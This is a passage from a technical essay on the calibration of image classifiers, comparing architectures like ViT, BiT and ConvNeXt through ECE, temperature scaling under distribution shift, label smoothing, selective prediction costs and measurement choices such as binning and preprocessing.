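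- If ECE is proportional to the square of the error ($k = 2$), the fall in error would bring it down to 12.3%, which leaves 4.0 points.

These exponents are only examples. Pinto and colleagues did not test a network that is 53% accurate on ImageNet-A without extra pretraining, so their data cannot show which figure is closer.

Pretraining's smaller effect at fixed accuracy therefore doesn't mean that it matters less overall. A hospital choosing between the two versions of ConvNeXt-B should look at the total of 14.3 points, because it will get both the higher accuracy and the better calibration. The smaller figure is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether pretraining improves calibration beyond what fewer mistakes would explain, or to a buyer choosing between equally accurate models.

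*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the smaller quantity the controlled direct effect and considers it legitimate to estimate, but warns that the estimate can be wrong when an unobserved factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. For image classifiers, the training recipe is an obvious candidate for such a factor. A network without extra pretraining needs some other advantage, such as a better recipe, to match the accuracy of a pretrained one. If that recipe also improves calibration, the comparison will understate the benefit of pretraining. The ConvNeXt-B and BiT-R152x4 in the table may be such a pair.

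*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes a similar distinction for accuracy under shift. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on the original test set. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. A useful method should improve both, because a model can exceed its predicted accuracy under shift and still be less accurate there than the model it replaces.

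Holding accuracy fixed was reasonable for the 2021 study's main question, which was whether a larger or more heavily pretrained BiT could match the calibration of a ViT with the same accuracy. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that size and pretraining matter little for calibration. A ranking of architecture against pretraining also has to treat the two alike, because holding accuracy fixed removes any calibration gain that an architecture achieves by making fewer mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues did not hold accuracy fixed when they found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Their result is a total effect that includes any gain from higher accuracy, which suits the practical advice they wanted to give.

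### When accuracy is worth more than calibration

Within most families, a user must choose between a larger model that is more accurate on ordinary images and a smaller one that is slightly better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared the two in a setting called selective prediction, where the user can reject a prediction, for example by sending the picture to a doctor. Rejection has a fixed cost, and accepting a wrong prediction has a higher one. The user rejects the least confident predictions, so the average cost per picture is

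$$\text{cost} = c_w (1 - r)\, e_r + c_a r$$

where $r$ is the share of pictures rejected, $e_r$ is the error rate on the rest, $c_w$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $c_a$ is the cost of a rejection. They varied $r$ and the ratio of the two costs for eight pairs of models, on ordinary images and on ImageNet-R. Four of the pairs were:

| More accurate model | Better calibrated model | Advantage in error (points) | Advantage in ECE (points) |
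|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | BiT-R50x1 | 8 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | ViT-B/32 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| BiT-R101x3, longer pretraining | BiT-R101x3, shorter pretraining | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| ResNeXt-WSL 32d | ViT-B/32 | 3 | 3 |

BiT-R152x4 had a lower cost than BiT-R50x1 at every cost ratio when the user rejected at most about 70% of the images. A classifier that rejects more than that is of little use. The other pairs gave similar results, and the better calibrated model had the lower cost only in a few cases with very high rejection rates. This is unsurprising for the first three pairs, because the accuracy gap is at least six times the ECE gap. The last pair is the fairest test, and the more accurate model still had the lower cost in most practical settings.

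Calibration has little effect on this analysis, however. Both models reject the same share of pictures, so the rejection cost $c_a r$ is the same for both, and the model that makes fewer mistakes on the pictures it keeps has the lower total cost. For example, if each model rejects 300 of 1,000 pictures, and model A then makes 40 mistakes and model B makes 90, A has the lower total cost whether a mistake costs 10 or 100 times as much as a rejection. Only the order of the confidences matters, because it determines which pictures the user rejects.

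Correcting confidences without changing their order has no effect in this setting, even if it reduces ECE to zero. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this point about post-hoc calibration in general. Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can slightly reorder images whose remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes. In the paper's CIFAR-100 tests, it consistently improved ECE but hardly changed how well the classifiers chose which predictions to reject. Averaging five separately trained networks improved this choice most, because it changed the order.

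*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives stronger support for choosing the more accurate model, provided its confidence scores are corrected first. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 trained ImageNet classifiers and found that some very accurate ones ranked their predictions poorly by confidence. An EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get its error rate below 5% however many images it rejected, while a less accurate ViT-B/32 reached 2% by keeping 36% of them. Cattelan and Silva then replaced the softmax confidence with the largest raw score, after rescaling each image's scores with a setting tuned on up to 5,000 images. With this change, the EfficientNet reached 2% error while keeping 55% of the images. After the correction, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its selective prediction performance, and the results were consistent on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C.

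So the more accurate model is usually the better choice for selective prediction, as long as the user first checks how well it ranks its predictions by confidence. ECE is a poor substitute for that check. In the same study, the method that calibrated best improved selective prediction only a little, and the best methods for selective prediction sometimes made calibration worse.

Calibration matters much more when the user sets a confidence threshold than when the user sets a rejection rate. Accepting a prediction that has probability $p$ of being right costs $(1 - p)\,c_w$ on average, so accepting is cheaper than rejecting when $p$ is above $1 - c_a / c_w$. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier overconfident, and predictions made with 92% confidence are right only 75% of the time. The user accepts them at an average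 cost of 2.5 reviews each, when sending them to a doctor would have cost one review each. With a fixed rejection rate, the user avoids this error but accepts more mistakes when the images become harder.

The analysis also treats every mistake as equally serious. Rabanser and Papernot list this as a limitation of their theory, and it matters in medicine, where missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole. A doctor might want a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above 5%, even if the predicted class is "harmless". That decision depends on the melanoma probability, which top-label ECE ignores when melanoma isn't the predicted class. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of real errors are complex and could lead to a different choice of model.

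## Overconfidence, underconfidence and temperature scaling under shift

A network can have a low ECE on shifted images because its confidence falls along with its accuracy as the images get harder, or because it was underconfident on unshifted images and the shift lowered its accuracy to the level of its confidence. ECE measured without temperature scaling does not distinguish these cases, and several of the results that favour ConvNeXt and other recent networks under shift come from such measurements.

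### How a shift can lower ECE

Shifts usually lower accuracy faster than confidence. Minderer and colleagues showed this by calculating the temperature that would suit each model best at each severity of ImageNet-C. A value above 1 means that the model is overconfident on those images, and a value below 1 that it is underconfident. Most models needed a value slightly above 1 on ordinary images and higher values as the corruption got worse. (The figure caption describes the value as a factor that multiplies the raw scores, but it has to be the number that divides them if values above 1 are to mean overconfidence.)

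The effect of a shift on ECE therefore depends on the network's calibration before the shift. The table shows two invented networks with the same accuracy at three severities of damage. Network A is slightly overconfident on ordinary images, and network B is clearly underconfident. All figures are percentages, and the gap is confidence minus accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy, both | Confidence, A | Gap, A | Confidence, B | Gap, B |
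|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 84 | +4 | 70 | −10 |
| Mild damage | 70 | 78 | +8 | 65 | −5 |
| Moderate damage | 55 | 69 | +14 | 57 | +2 |
| Severe damage | 35 | 57 | +22 | 47 | +12 |

If a network is overconfident in every bin, or underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. A's ECE rises at every step, from 4% to 22%. B's falls from 10% to 5% to 2% as its accuracy drops towards its confidence, then rises to 12% once accuracy is well below confidence. B has the lower ECE at all three severities, but its confidence responds less to the damage. From ordinary to severely damaged images, B's confidence falls by 23 points and A's by 27, while both lose 45 points of accuracy.

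Temperature scaling on ordinary images removes the advantage B had from starting out underconfident. Suppose, for simplicity, that scaling lowers A's average confidence by 4 points and raises B's by 10 at every severity. Both networks then have no gap on ordinary images. At the three severities, A's gaps are 4, 10 and 18 points and B's are 5, 12 and 22, so A is now better calibrated on all the damaged images.

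Temperature scaling changes middling confidences more than very high ones. With two classes and a temperature of 0.75, a confidence of 97% becomes 99%, but 70% becomes 76%. Middling confidences are more common on corrupted images, so a temperature fitted on ordinary images can have its largest effect on corrupted ones.

### EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and label smoothing

The 2021 comparison included one real case like network B, the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family. Before temperature scaling, its ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, but after scaling it rose with severity, as in every other family. Minderer and colleagues concluded that such models are biased towards a high level of shift and do worse when there is little or none, so they are not better calibrated in general.

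They suspected label smoothing, which the developers of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent had used and those of the other families in the comparison had not. An ordinary training label gives 100% to the correct class. Label smoothing takes a small share $\alpha$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{target} = (1 - \alpha)\, y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a picture of a Persian cat has a target of 90.01% for that class and 0.01% for each other class. A network that reproduced these targets exactly would be 90% confident even on pictures it always classified correctly, so it would be underconfident on them.

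Müller, Kornblith and Hinton had reported earlier, in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), that label smoothing lowered ECE and could replace temperature scaling. In one test, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ gave an ECE of 3.5%, lower than that of an uncorrected network trained on ordinary labels. Temperature scaling reduced the ordinary network's ECE further, to 2.2%, although they hadn't tuned $\alpha$ much.

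Minderer and colleagues tested label smoothing under shift by training copies of EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and measuring each copy's ECE on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, smoothed copies had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the corruption severity. After they fitted temperatures on ordinary images, the copy trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly.

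This is one of the cleanest experiments on this question because the copies share their architecture and training images. Label smoothing lowered confidence by a roughly fixed amount, which was right for one shift severity and wrong for the rest. Minderer and colleagues recommend training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards, at least when calibration is the concern.

The same pattern appears under natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident outputs. For networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved the ECE of the standard loss on two tasks with everyday photographs. Among networks fine-tuned from foundation models, it was best under shift on six tasks, but on three of those it worsened calibration on ordinary images. After a post-training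 correction, none of the special losses consistently beat the standard one. This result is similar to, but slightly weaker than, the 2021 finding that smoothing did harm after scaling.

Label smoothing doesn't always leave a network underconfident. Most of the ViT recipes that Galil and colleagues compared used it at about the same strength, including recipes that produced very well calibrated ViTs. Later fine-tuning can reset a network's confidence, and other parts of a recipe, such as CutMix, may lower it in the same way as smoothing. Underconfidence therefore has to be measured, because a list of training settings is a poor guide to it.

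### ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet and found that the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. These three were more accurate on ordinary images than ResNet, ViT and Swin, but had higher ECEs. The error was mostly in average confidence, so a single temperature could cut the ECE of the study's ConvNeXt-B weights from 9.4% to 1.6%.

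The six networks were then tested on 19 types of corruption at five severities. As severity increased, uncorrected ECE rose for the older networks, as usual, but fell for the newer ones even though their accuracy was falling too. From ordinary images to ImageNet-V2, ECE likewise fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

These changes favor the newer networks, but the starting levels also matter. ConvNeXt began at 9.4%, so it must have ended between 5.7% and 7.2% on ImageNet-V2. ViT began at 3.8% and must have ended between 5.4% and 8.9%. ConvNeXt improved and ViT got worse, but they may have finished at about the same level. Hekler and colleagues attribute the improvement to shift raising confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the initial underconfidence.

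If that is right, correcting underconfidence on ordinary images should worsen calibration under strong shift, and for EVA it did. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5, compared with no scaling. Corrections fitted on ordinary images worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift. ResNet and ViT benefited on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence and so also reduces overconfidence under shift, though not by enough. When a network is underconfident, the fitted temperature is below 1, and the resulting increase in confidence adds to the overconfidence that shift causes.

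None of the corrections changed Swin's calibration much, on either ordinary or shifted images. Hekler and colleagues suggest that something in its design may hinder recalibration. A simpler explanation may be that its average confidence was already about right, which would leave a single temperature almost nothing to correct.

Hekler and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, which can raise some confidences and lower others. These included isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, and a method based on smooth curves. Both were better than temperature scaling on ordinary images, but their advantage shrank as corruption got worse, and on ViT at severity 5 temperature scaling beat both. A more flexible correction fits the ordinary images more closely, which helps little when the relationship between confidence and accuracy has changed.

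They recommend ConvNeXt for users who need reliable calibration, because temperature scaling easily fixes its error on ordinary images and its confidence estimates hold up under shift. But to the extent that the offset explains why the estimates hold up, fixing the error on ordinary images removes that benefit. Another of their findings supports the recommendation better. Under severe shift, the newer networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones after correction, which the offset doesn't explain.

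### A ResNet and a ViT at the highest severity

In *TrustMix* (November 2026), Ziomek, Osborne and Teh show the same reversal in a convolutional network (ResNet-152) and a transformer (ViT-B/16), both from the torchvision library. They fitted each correction on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested it on the other half. For the shifted test, they applied one randomly chosen corruption at severity 5 to each test image. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over three random splits.

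| Correction | ViT, ordinary | ViT, severity 5 | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 4.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.2 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| Density-aware calibration | 3.7 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| TrustMix | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Without temperature scaling, both networks look better calibrated on the most heavily damaged images than on clean ones. The ResNet's ECE falls from 13.2% on clean images to 4.0% on the most damaged, but this probably doesn't reflect a sensible response to damage. With temperature scaling, its ECE rises from 3.5% to 18.3%. Ziomek and colleagues don't discuss underconfidence, but it is the only plausible reason why temperature scaling helps so much on clean images and does so much harm on damaged ones.

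Temperature scaling reverses how the ViT's advantage changes under shift. Before scaling, the ViT is better by 7 points on ordinary images but by only 1 point at severity 5. After scaling, the two networks are level on ordinary images, and the ViT is better by 8 points at severity 5. Comparing only the uncorrected figures would therefore miss most of the ViT's advantage under shift. The scaled result resembles the 2021 result on ImageNet-C, in which ViT's ECE rose more slowly than BiT's.

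The study doesn't report accuracy, however, so it is unclear how much of the 8 points comes from the ViT making fewer mistakes. It also doesn't give the version of the weights. Galil and colleagues placed torchvision's ViT recipe, which includes CutMix, outside their better calibrated group, so the study may not show how well calibrated a ViT can be.

The ECE of another ViT-B/16 moved in the opposite direction. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the ECE of a single pretrained ViT-B/16 rose from about 4% to about 10% over the five severities of ImageNet-C, as accuracy fell to 44%. The ViT in the TrustMix study had an uncorrected ECE of 2.8% at severity 5. Since both networks have the same architecture, architecture alone does not determine whether uncorrected ECE rises or falls under corruption.

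### Why one temperature does not fit every severity

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the failure of temperature scaling under shift to differences in image difficulty. Shifted test images are usually harder than the images used to fit the temperature, so a temperature that suits one set is wrong for the other. The proposed method fits one correction on easy ordinary images and another on a severely shifted set, then combines them according to the test images. It improves calibration under shift without worsening it on ordinary images, but it requires a labelled set of difficult images.

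*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for a ResNet and a DenseNet on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and applied them unchanged to another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The networks were used to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. All four temperatures were below 1 (0.75 to 0.82), so both networks had been underconfident on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, scaling had no consistent effect on ECE, but it raised the networks' confidence in their wrong predictions.

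That increase occurs because, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, a temperature below 1 moves every probability further from 50%, whether the prediction is right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.75, a mistaken diagnosis made with 82% confidence becomes one made with 88%, so a doctor who reviews only predictions below 85% would now miss it. The change is worthwhile on the original images, because most predictions there are right and had too little confidence, but it does more harm when there are more mistakes. ECE can hide this harm because it averages the harm to wrong predictions with the benefit to right ones.

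Temperature scaling also failed on satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clean images and found that it was raising ECE by cloud severity 4, though it still improved negative log-likelihood at severity 5. They also replaced the networks' last layer with one based on a Gaussian process, which produces its own uncertainty estimates. This roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. A layer that was less confident on all images would produce much the same result.

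### Corrections that add an offset on purpose

Some methods that improve calibration under shift appear to work by making the network underconfident on ordinary images. The simplest, which Roschewitz and colleagues recommend for a single network, is to add pictures of textures unrelated to the task to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture image for every ten ordinary images worked best. Temperature scaling fitted this way was the most consistent method across their eight tasks, and at least as good as a recent method designed for shift. It helped even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

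The extra images presumably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on everything and would explain why the method sometimes made calibration on ordinary images substantially worse. The method is still a better way to create an offset than label smoothing, because the user can choose the offset's size after training and undo it without retraining the network. But a single temperature can be right for only one level of difficulty.

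Avoiding the trade-off requires a correction that varies by image. Density-aware calibration raises the temperature for images whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. TrustMix uses a similar distance to decide how far to replace the network's scores with a fallback calculated from the network's average scores on the training images. In the table above, TrustMix had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE in every column, although Ziomek and colleagues fitted it on ordinary images only. On ImageNet with the ViT, its distance had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the network's loss on each image. The network's features therefore contained information about how unusual an image was, but the softmax confidence reflected little of it.

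At severity 5, TrustMix brought confidence closer to accuracy but did not improve negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probabilities given to the true classes. Negative log-likelihood was 3.28 for the ViT and 3.67 for the ResNet, against 3.25 and 3.49 with no correction.

Averaging the predictions of several networks has a similar benefit for a different reason. In the ImageNet-C test, the single ViT-B/16 reached an ECE of 10%, while an ensemble of separately trained networks stayed at 1% to 2%. The study's approximation of an ensemble, which takes less compute, did too. Separately trained networks tend to differ more in their predictions on corrupted images, and averaging differing predictions lowers confidence. The reduction is therefore probably greatest on the images where it is most needed, which no fixed temperature can achieve.

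Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. Fitting temperatures to the member networks before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble gave better calibration on ordinary images. This fits the offset mechanism, since averaging calibrated members probably leaves the ensemble a little underconfident on ordinary images, which helps under shift. Adding texture pictures as well often made ensembles worse on both kinds of images, perhaps because averaging and texture pictures together lowered confidence too much.

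### Better calibration or a lucky offset

The offset better explains cases where ECE falls as images get worse. If a network's confidence followed its accuracy, it would need about the same temperature at every severity, but Minderer and colleagues found that most models need higher temperatures as severity rises. In the TrustMix study, correcting average confidence on ordinary images reversed the falling trend. Hekler and colleagues did not see this trend on corrupted skin images. Their explanation, pretraining on similar images, remains possible, but fine-tuning for a new task also replaces the last layer and with it the network's average confidence, so fine-tuning may have removed the offset.

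Some differences between networks remain after temperature scaling. The scaled ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 had almost the same ECE on ordinary images but were 8 points apart at severity 5. In the 2021 comparison, ViT and Mixer were still better calibrated than BiT on corrupted images after scaling. In Hekler and colleagues' study, the newer networks were still better calibrated than the older ones under severe shift after correction. These networks differ in how well their confidence follows their accuracy, but temperature scaling doesn't show whether the reason is architecture, training recipe or pretraining.

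An offset may still be useful to some users. For example, a network that is underconfident on sharp pictures may suit someone who knows that a camera will always produce blurred ones. But a study that tests one level of shift and presents the result as robustness is misleading, because at another level the same network could be underconfident by 10 points or overconfident by 12, like network B.

### Raw or scaled confidence when comparing families

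ECE after temperature scaling is the better measure for comparing the calibration of architectures. Label smoothing or image mixing during training can change average confidence by several points, and fitting a temperature on a few thousand labelled images can undo this. Without scaling, the comparison would attribute this effect of training to the architecture. The temperature should be fitted only on unshifted images, as in the 2021 study, so that the ECE on shifted images still includes the overconfidence that the shift adds.

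Temperature scaling removes any direct effect that part of an architecture has on average confidence, along with the effects of the training recipe. Reporting both scaled and unscaled figures is therefore sensible, especially since a large difference between them is a sign that the network started out overconfident or underconfident.

Raw ECE figures suit a user who will download a network and use its confidences unchanged, perhaps because they have no labelled images to fit a temperature with. That user needs to know the ECE of those particular weights on images like their own. Comparing raw figures can identify the best network to download, but it gives little evidence about the design, because another set of weights with the same name may have a different average confidence.

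Pinto and colleagues compared 13 networks without temperature scaling and found ViT-L/16 slightly worse calibrated than ConvNeXt-B and both Swins on most of the shifted sets. Networks are commonly overconfident or underconfident on ordinary images by as much as those gaps. The Swins may well have been underconfident on ordinary images, which would have reduced their overconfidence under shift, whereas the ViTs had hardly any such offset. Temperature scaling would probably change the Swins' results most, and it could put ViT-L/16 ahead of them on some of the shifted sets.

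## How measurement choices change the ranking

Two researchers can get different expected calibration errors (ECEs) for the same network on the same images if they use different numbers of bins, preprocess the images differently or keep different confidence scores. These choices matter most when ranking well-calibrated networks, whose ECEs often differ by only about one percentage point.

### Why ECE reads too high on a finite test set

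Even a perfectly calibrated network almost never gets an ECE of 0. Among 400 predictions made with 80% confidence, 320 are right on average, but one test might have 312 right and another 327. Both results increase ECE, because it uses the absolute gap in each bin, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel.

Minderer and colleagues derive the size of this excess for a version of ECE that squares each gap, which makes the algebra easier. Let $C$ be the confidence of a prediction, and let $A$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The true gap in a bin is the average of $C - A$ over all pictures of that kind, and the measured gap is the average over the $n$ pictures in the bin. On average, the square of the measured gap equals the square of the true gap plus $V[C-A]/n$, where $V$ is the variance. This extra term is positive in practice, so the estimate is too high. The variance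 expands to

$$V[C-A] = V[C] + V[A] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C,A]$$

If a share $a$ of the predictions in the bin are right, then $V[A] = a(1-a)$. Let $d$ be the average confidence of the right predictions minus that of the wrong ones. The covariance is then $a(1-a)d$, which gives

$$V[C-A] = V[C] + a(1-a)(1-2d)$$

The lemma in the 2021 appendix has $(1-d)$ where it should have $(1-2d)$. Its proof correctly ends with $(1-2d)$, because the covariance enters twice. The misprint makes little numerical difference, since $d$ is at most the width of the bin. In a bin from 78% to 82% confidence, the factor is at least 0.92 by the correct formula and at least 0.96 by the printed one.

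The inflation in ECE depends on each bin's accuracy $a$ through $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.02 at 98%. A more accurate network has more of its predictions in bins with accuracy near 100%, so its ECE is inflated less.

Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, so sampling variation gives even a perfectly calibrated bin a positive expected gap. If the bin has accuracy $a$ and contains $n$ pictures, its measured gap is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that standard deviation. At 80% accuracy, it is 1.6 percentage points with 400 pictures and 3.2 points with 100.

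The 2021 study used 100 bins, so each bin held 400 images for ordinary ImageNet and 100 for ImageNet-V2. The smallest BiT had a scaled ECE of 1.85% on ordinary ImageNet, only slightly above the 1.6 points that chance alone produces in a bin with 80% accuracy. Chance produces less error over a whole test set, because many bins have accuracies near 100%. For example, a network with 80% overall accuracy might have 98% accuracy in half of its bins, 85% in another 20%, 60% in 15% and 35% in the remaining 15%. Even if this network were perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE would be about 1.1% on 40,000 images with 100 bins. The smallest ViT, also about 80% accurate, had a reported ECE of 1.0%, so its true miscalibration may be close to zero.

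This bias probably hides part of the gap between ViT and BiT at equal accuracy, and it doesn't create that gap. It is largest when the true gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, and it shrinks as that gap grows. For the network just described, a measured ECE of 1.8% would correspond to a true gap of about 1.5 points in every bin. Two equally accurate networks with measured ECEs of 1.1% and 1.8% could therefore have true ECEs of 0 and about 1.5%.

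Small bins have little effect on the larger ECEs measured under shift. In a bin of 100 images with 80% accuracy and a true gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy, the expected measured gap is about 5.4 points. After temperature scaling, most models had ECEs of 5% to 7% on ImageNet-V2 and 10% to 40% on ImageNet-A.

### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

ECE is also biased downward when bins are wide, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer images, which increases the upward bias from sampling noise.

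Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error for BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, the relationship was nearly linear, but whether the slope was positive or negative depended on the number of bins.

Two invented networks show how this happens. Network P is the 80% accurate one described above. Network Q is 89% accurate, with 70% of its bins at 98% accuracy, 15% at 85%, 8% at 60% and 7% at 35%. P is overconfident by 1.0 percentage point in every bin and Q by 1.2, so P is slightly better calibrated. The table gives the expected ECE on 40,000 images.

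| Number of bins | Pictures per bin | ECE of P (80% accurate) | ECE of Q (89% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 400 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 80 | 2.7% | 2.3% |

With 20 bins, the more accurate network has the higher ECE, which is the correct ranking. With 500 bins the ranking reverses, because sampling noise adds more to the ECE of the less accurate network.

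Using 100 bins, the 2021 study found that larger and longer-trained BiTs were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE. Using more bins biases ECE in favour of accurate models, so this trend is probably real, and the opposite trend at higher bin counts is probably an artefact. The same bias may mean that the study's results understate how much calibration worsens with size.

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* measured ECE on thousands of small convolutional networks, using between 5 and 500 bins. ECE rose with the number of bins, and it rose much more after temperature scaling, doubling at 100 bins and growing fivefold at 500. The bias explains this, because scaled networks have smaller true gaps. The scaled ECEs at 500 bins barely correlated with those at 100, so the ranking at one setting was almost useless for predicting the ranking at the other. The choice of bins also mattered more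 for networks trained for 12 epochs than for those trained for 200. The study recommends reporting results after temperature scaling at several bin counts.

Galil and colleagues write that, because of binning, overall accuracy doesn't affect ECE the way it affects the Brier score. This is nearly true for most of their 523 classifiers, because with 15 bins and 50,000 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of only about 0.4%, by the calculation used for network P. But their best ViT had an ECE of 0.54%, so the ranking of the very best models may be partly due to chance.

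### Results with other calibration metrics

Minderer and colleagues repeated their comparison with several variants of ECE. One squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large errors more weight. Others use the probabilities of all classes or compute a separate error for each class. The same families tended to be Pareto-optimal under every variant, and also under negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. The order of models within a family was less stable. For example, the ranking of the BiT models on ImageNet-V2 changed slightly between variants, but these models differ so much in accuracy that the changes would rarely affect which one to choose.

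The class-by-class metric, which used bins with equal numbers of images, is a weaker check than it appears. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* found that this type of metric was negatively correlated with the widely used ones on a small version of ImageNet. This is probably because almost all the probabilities for any one class are close to zero, so most bins describe classes that the network has effectively ruled out. The other metrics, including two that don't use bins, mostly agreed with ordinary ECE.

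The ranking of the 2021 families therefore does not depend on the metric. But all of these metrics use the same predictions, so any problem with how the researchers prepared the images would affect them all.

### Image preprocessing

For their main results, Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images the same way for all 13 networks, resizing each image to 256 by 256 pixels, cropping it to the central 224 by 224 and normalising the colours. They then repeated the tests with the settings that the timm library recommends for each network. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the shared settings first, then the figure for the recommended ones. All figures are percentages, without temperature scaling.

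| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ImageNet-V2 | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 → 80.05 | 3.49 → 1.58 | 8.49 → 1.75 | 42.94 → 19.73 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 75.85 → 82.04 | 5.10 → 1.16 | 10.21 → 4.33 | 36.68 → 15.79 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 → 84.49 | 9.38 → 6.28 | 15.75 → 10.94 | 29.93 → 12.17 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 → 85.53 | 2.87 → 2.87 | 2.91 → 2.91 | 8.28 → 8.28 |
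| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 → 84.33 | 1.81 → 1.72 | 5.34 → 5.52 | 11.99 → 12.55 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 → 84.81 | 8.40 → 8.52 | 4.92 → 5.11 | 8.77 → 8.57 |

Only the BiT models changed much between the shared and recommended settings, probably because their developers had fine-tuned them on larger images. The shared settings lowered BiT's accuracy more than its confidence. For BiT-R152x4, accuracy was 78% with the shared settings and 84% with the recommended ones, while average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 88% and 91%. Someone who saw only the shared-settings results could easily attribute BiT's calibration error to its convolutional architecture rather than to the wrong image size.

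The library's recommended settings for each network are a better basis for comparing architectures than shared settings, because they are closer to how the developers meant each network to work. Pinto and colleagues defend shared settings as fair because tuning the preparation for each network would require extra images to avoid overfitting the test set. However, they did not need to tune anything, since the library already publishes these recommendations.

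The paper correctly reports that its conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin don't change, but its finding that the ViTs are the best calibrated of all 13 networks on ordinary images does. With the recommended preprocessing settings, BiT-R101x1 has the lowest ECE on those images (1.16%, against 1.39% for ViT-B/16) and is four points more accurate than ViT-B/16. BiT-R50x1 has the lowest ECE on ImageNet-V2. These are small BiTs, and BiT-R152x4 is still the worst calibrated of the 13 on that set, so preprocessing explains only part of BiT's disadvantage.

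### Selection effects in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts networks with similar weaknesses at a disadvantage. Suppose a second ResNet and a ViT each misclassify a quarter of ordinary photographs, but the second ResNet misclassifies 80% of the images the first one got wrong and the ViT misclassifies 50%. On a test set made only of those images, the second ResNet is 20% accurate and the ViT is 50% accurate. If both have an average confidence of 60% on this set, their ECEs are at least 40% and 10%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

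Pinto and colleagues make the same objection, calling comparisons between ResNets and other architectures on this set unfair. They also found that the handicap depends on details of the test. With the recommended preprocessing, BiT-R50x1's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 10.97% to 26.89%, higher than ViT-B/16's 23.31%. (Their text gives 38.98% for BiT-R50x1, but that is its accuracy on ImageNet-R.)

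The handicap on ImageNet-A seems to apply to ResNets, not to convolutional networks in general. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B classified 35.8% of the images correctly and Swin-B 34.4%. ImageNet-A can therefore help compare ConvNeXt with transformers, but it is poor evidence against BiT, which uses ResNets.

### What happens when only 200 classes count

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Minderer and colleagues kept only the scores for those classes before computing confidence. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, because a network shouldn't be penalized for predicting a class that can't occur, but it also changes the confidence, sometimes by a lot.

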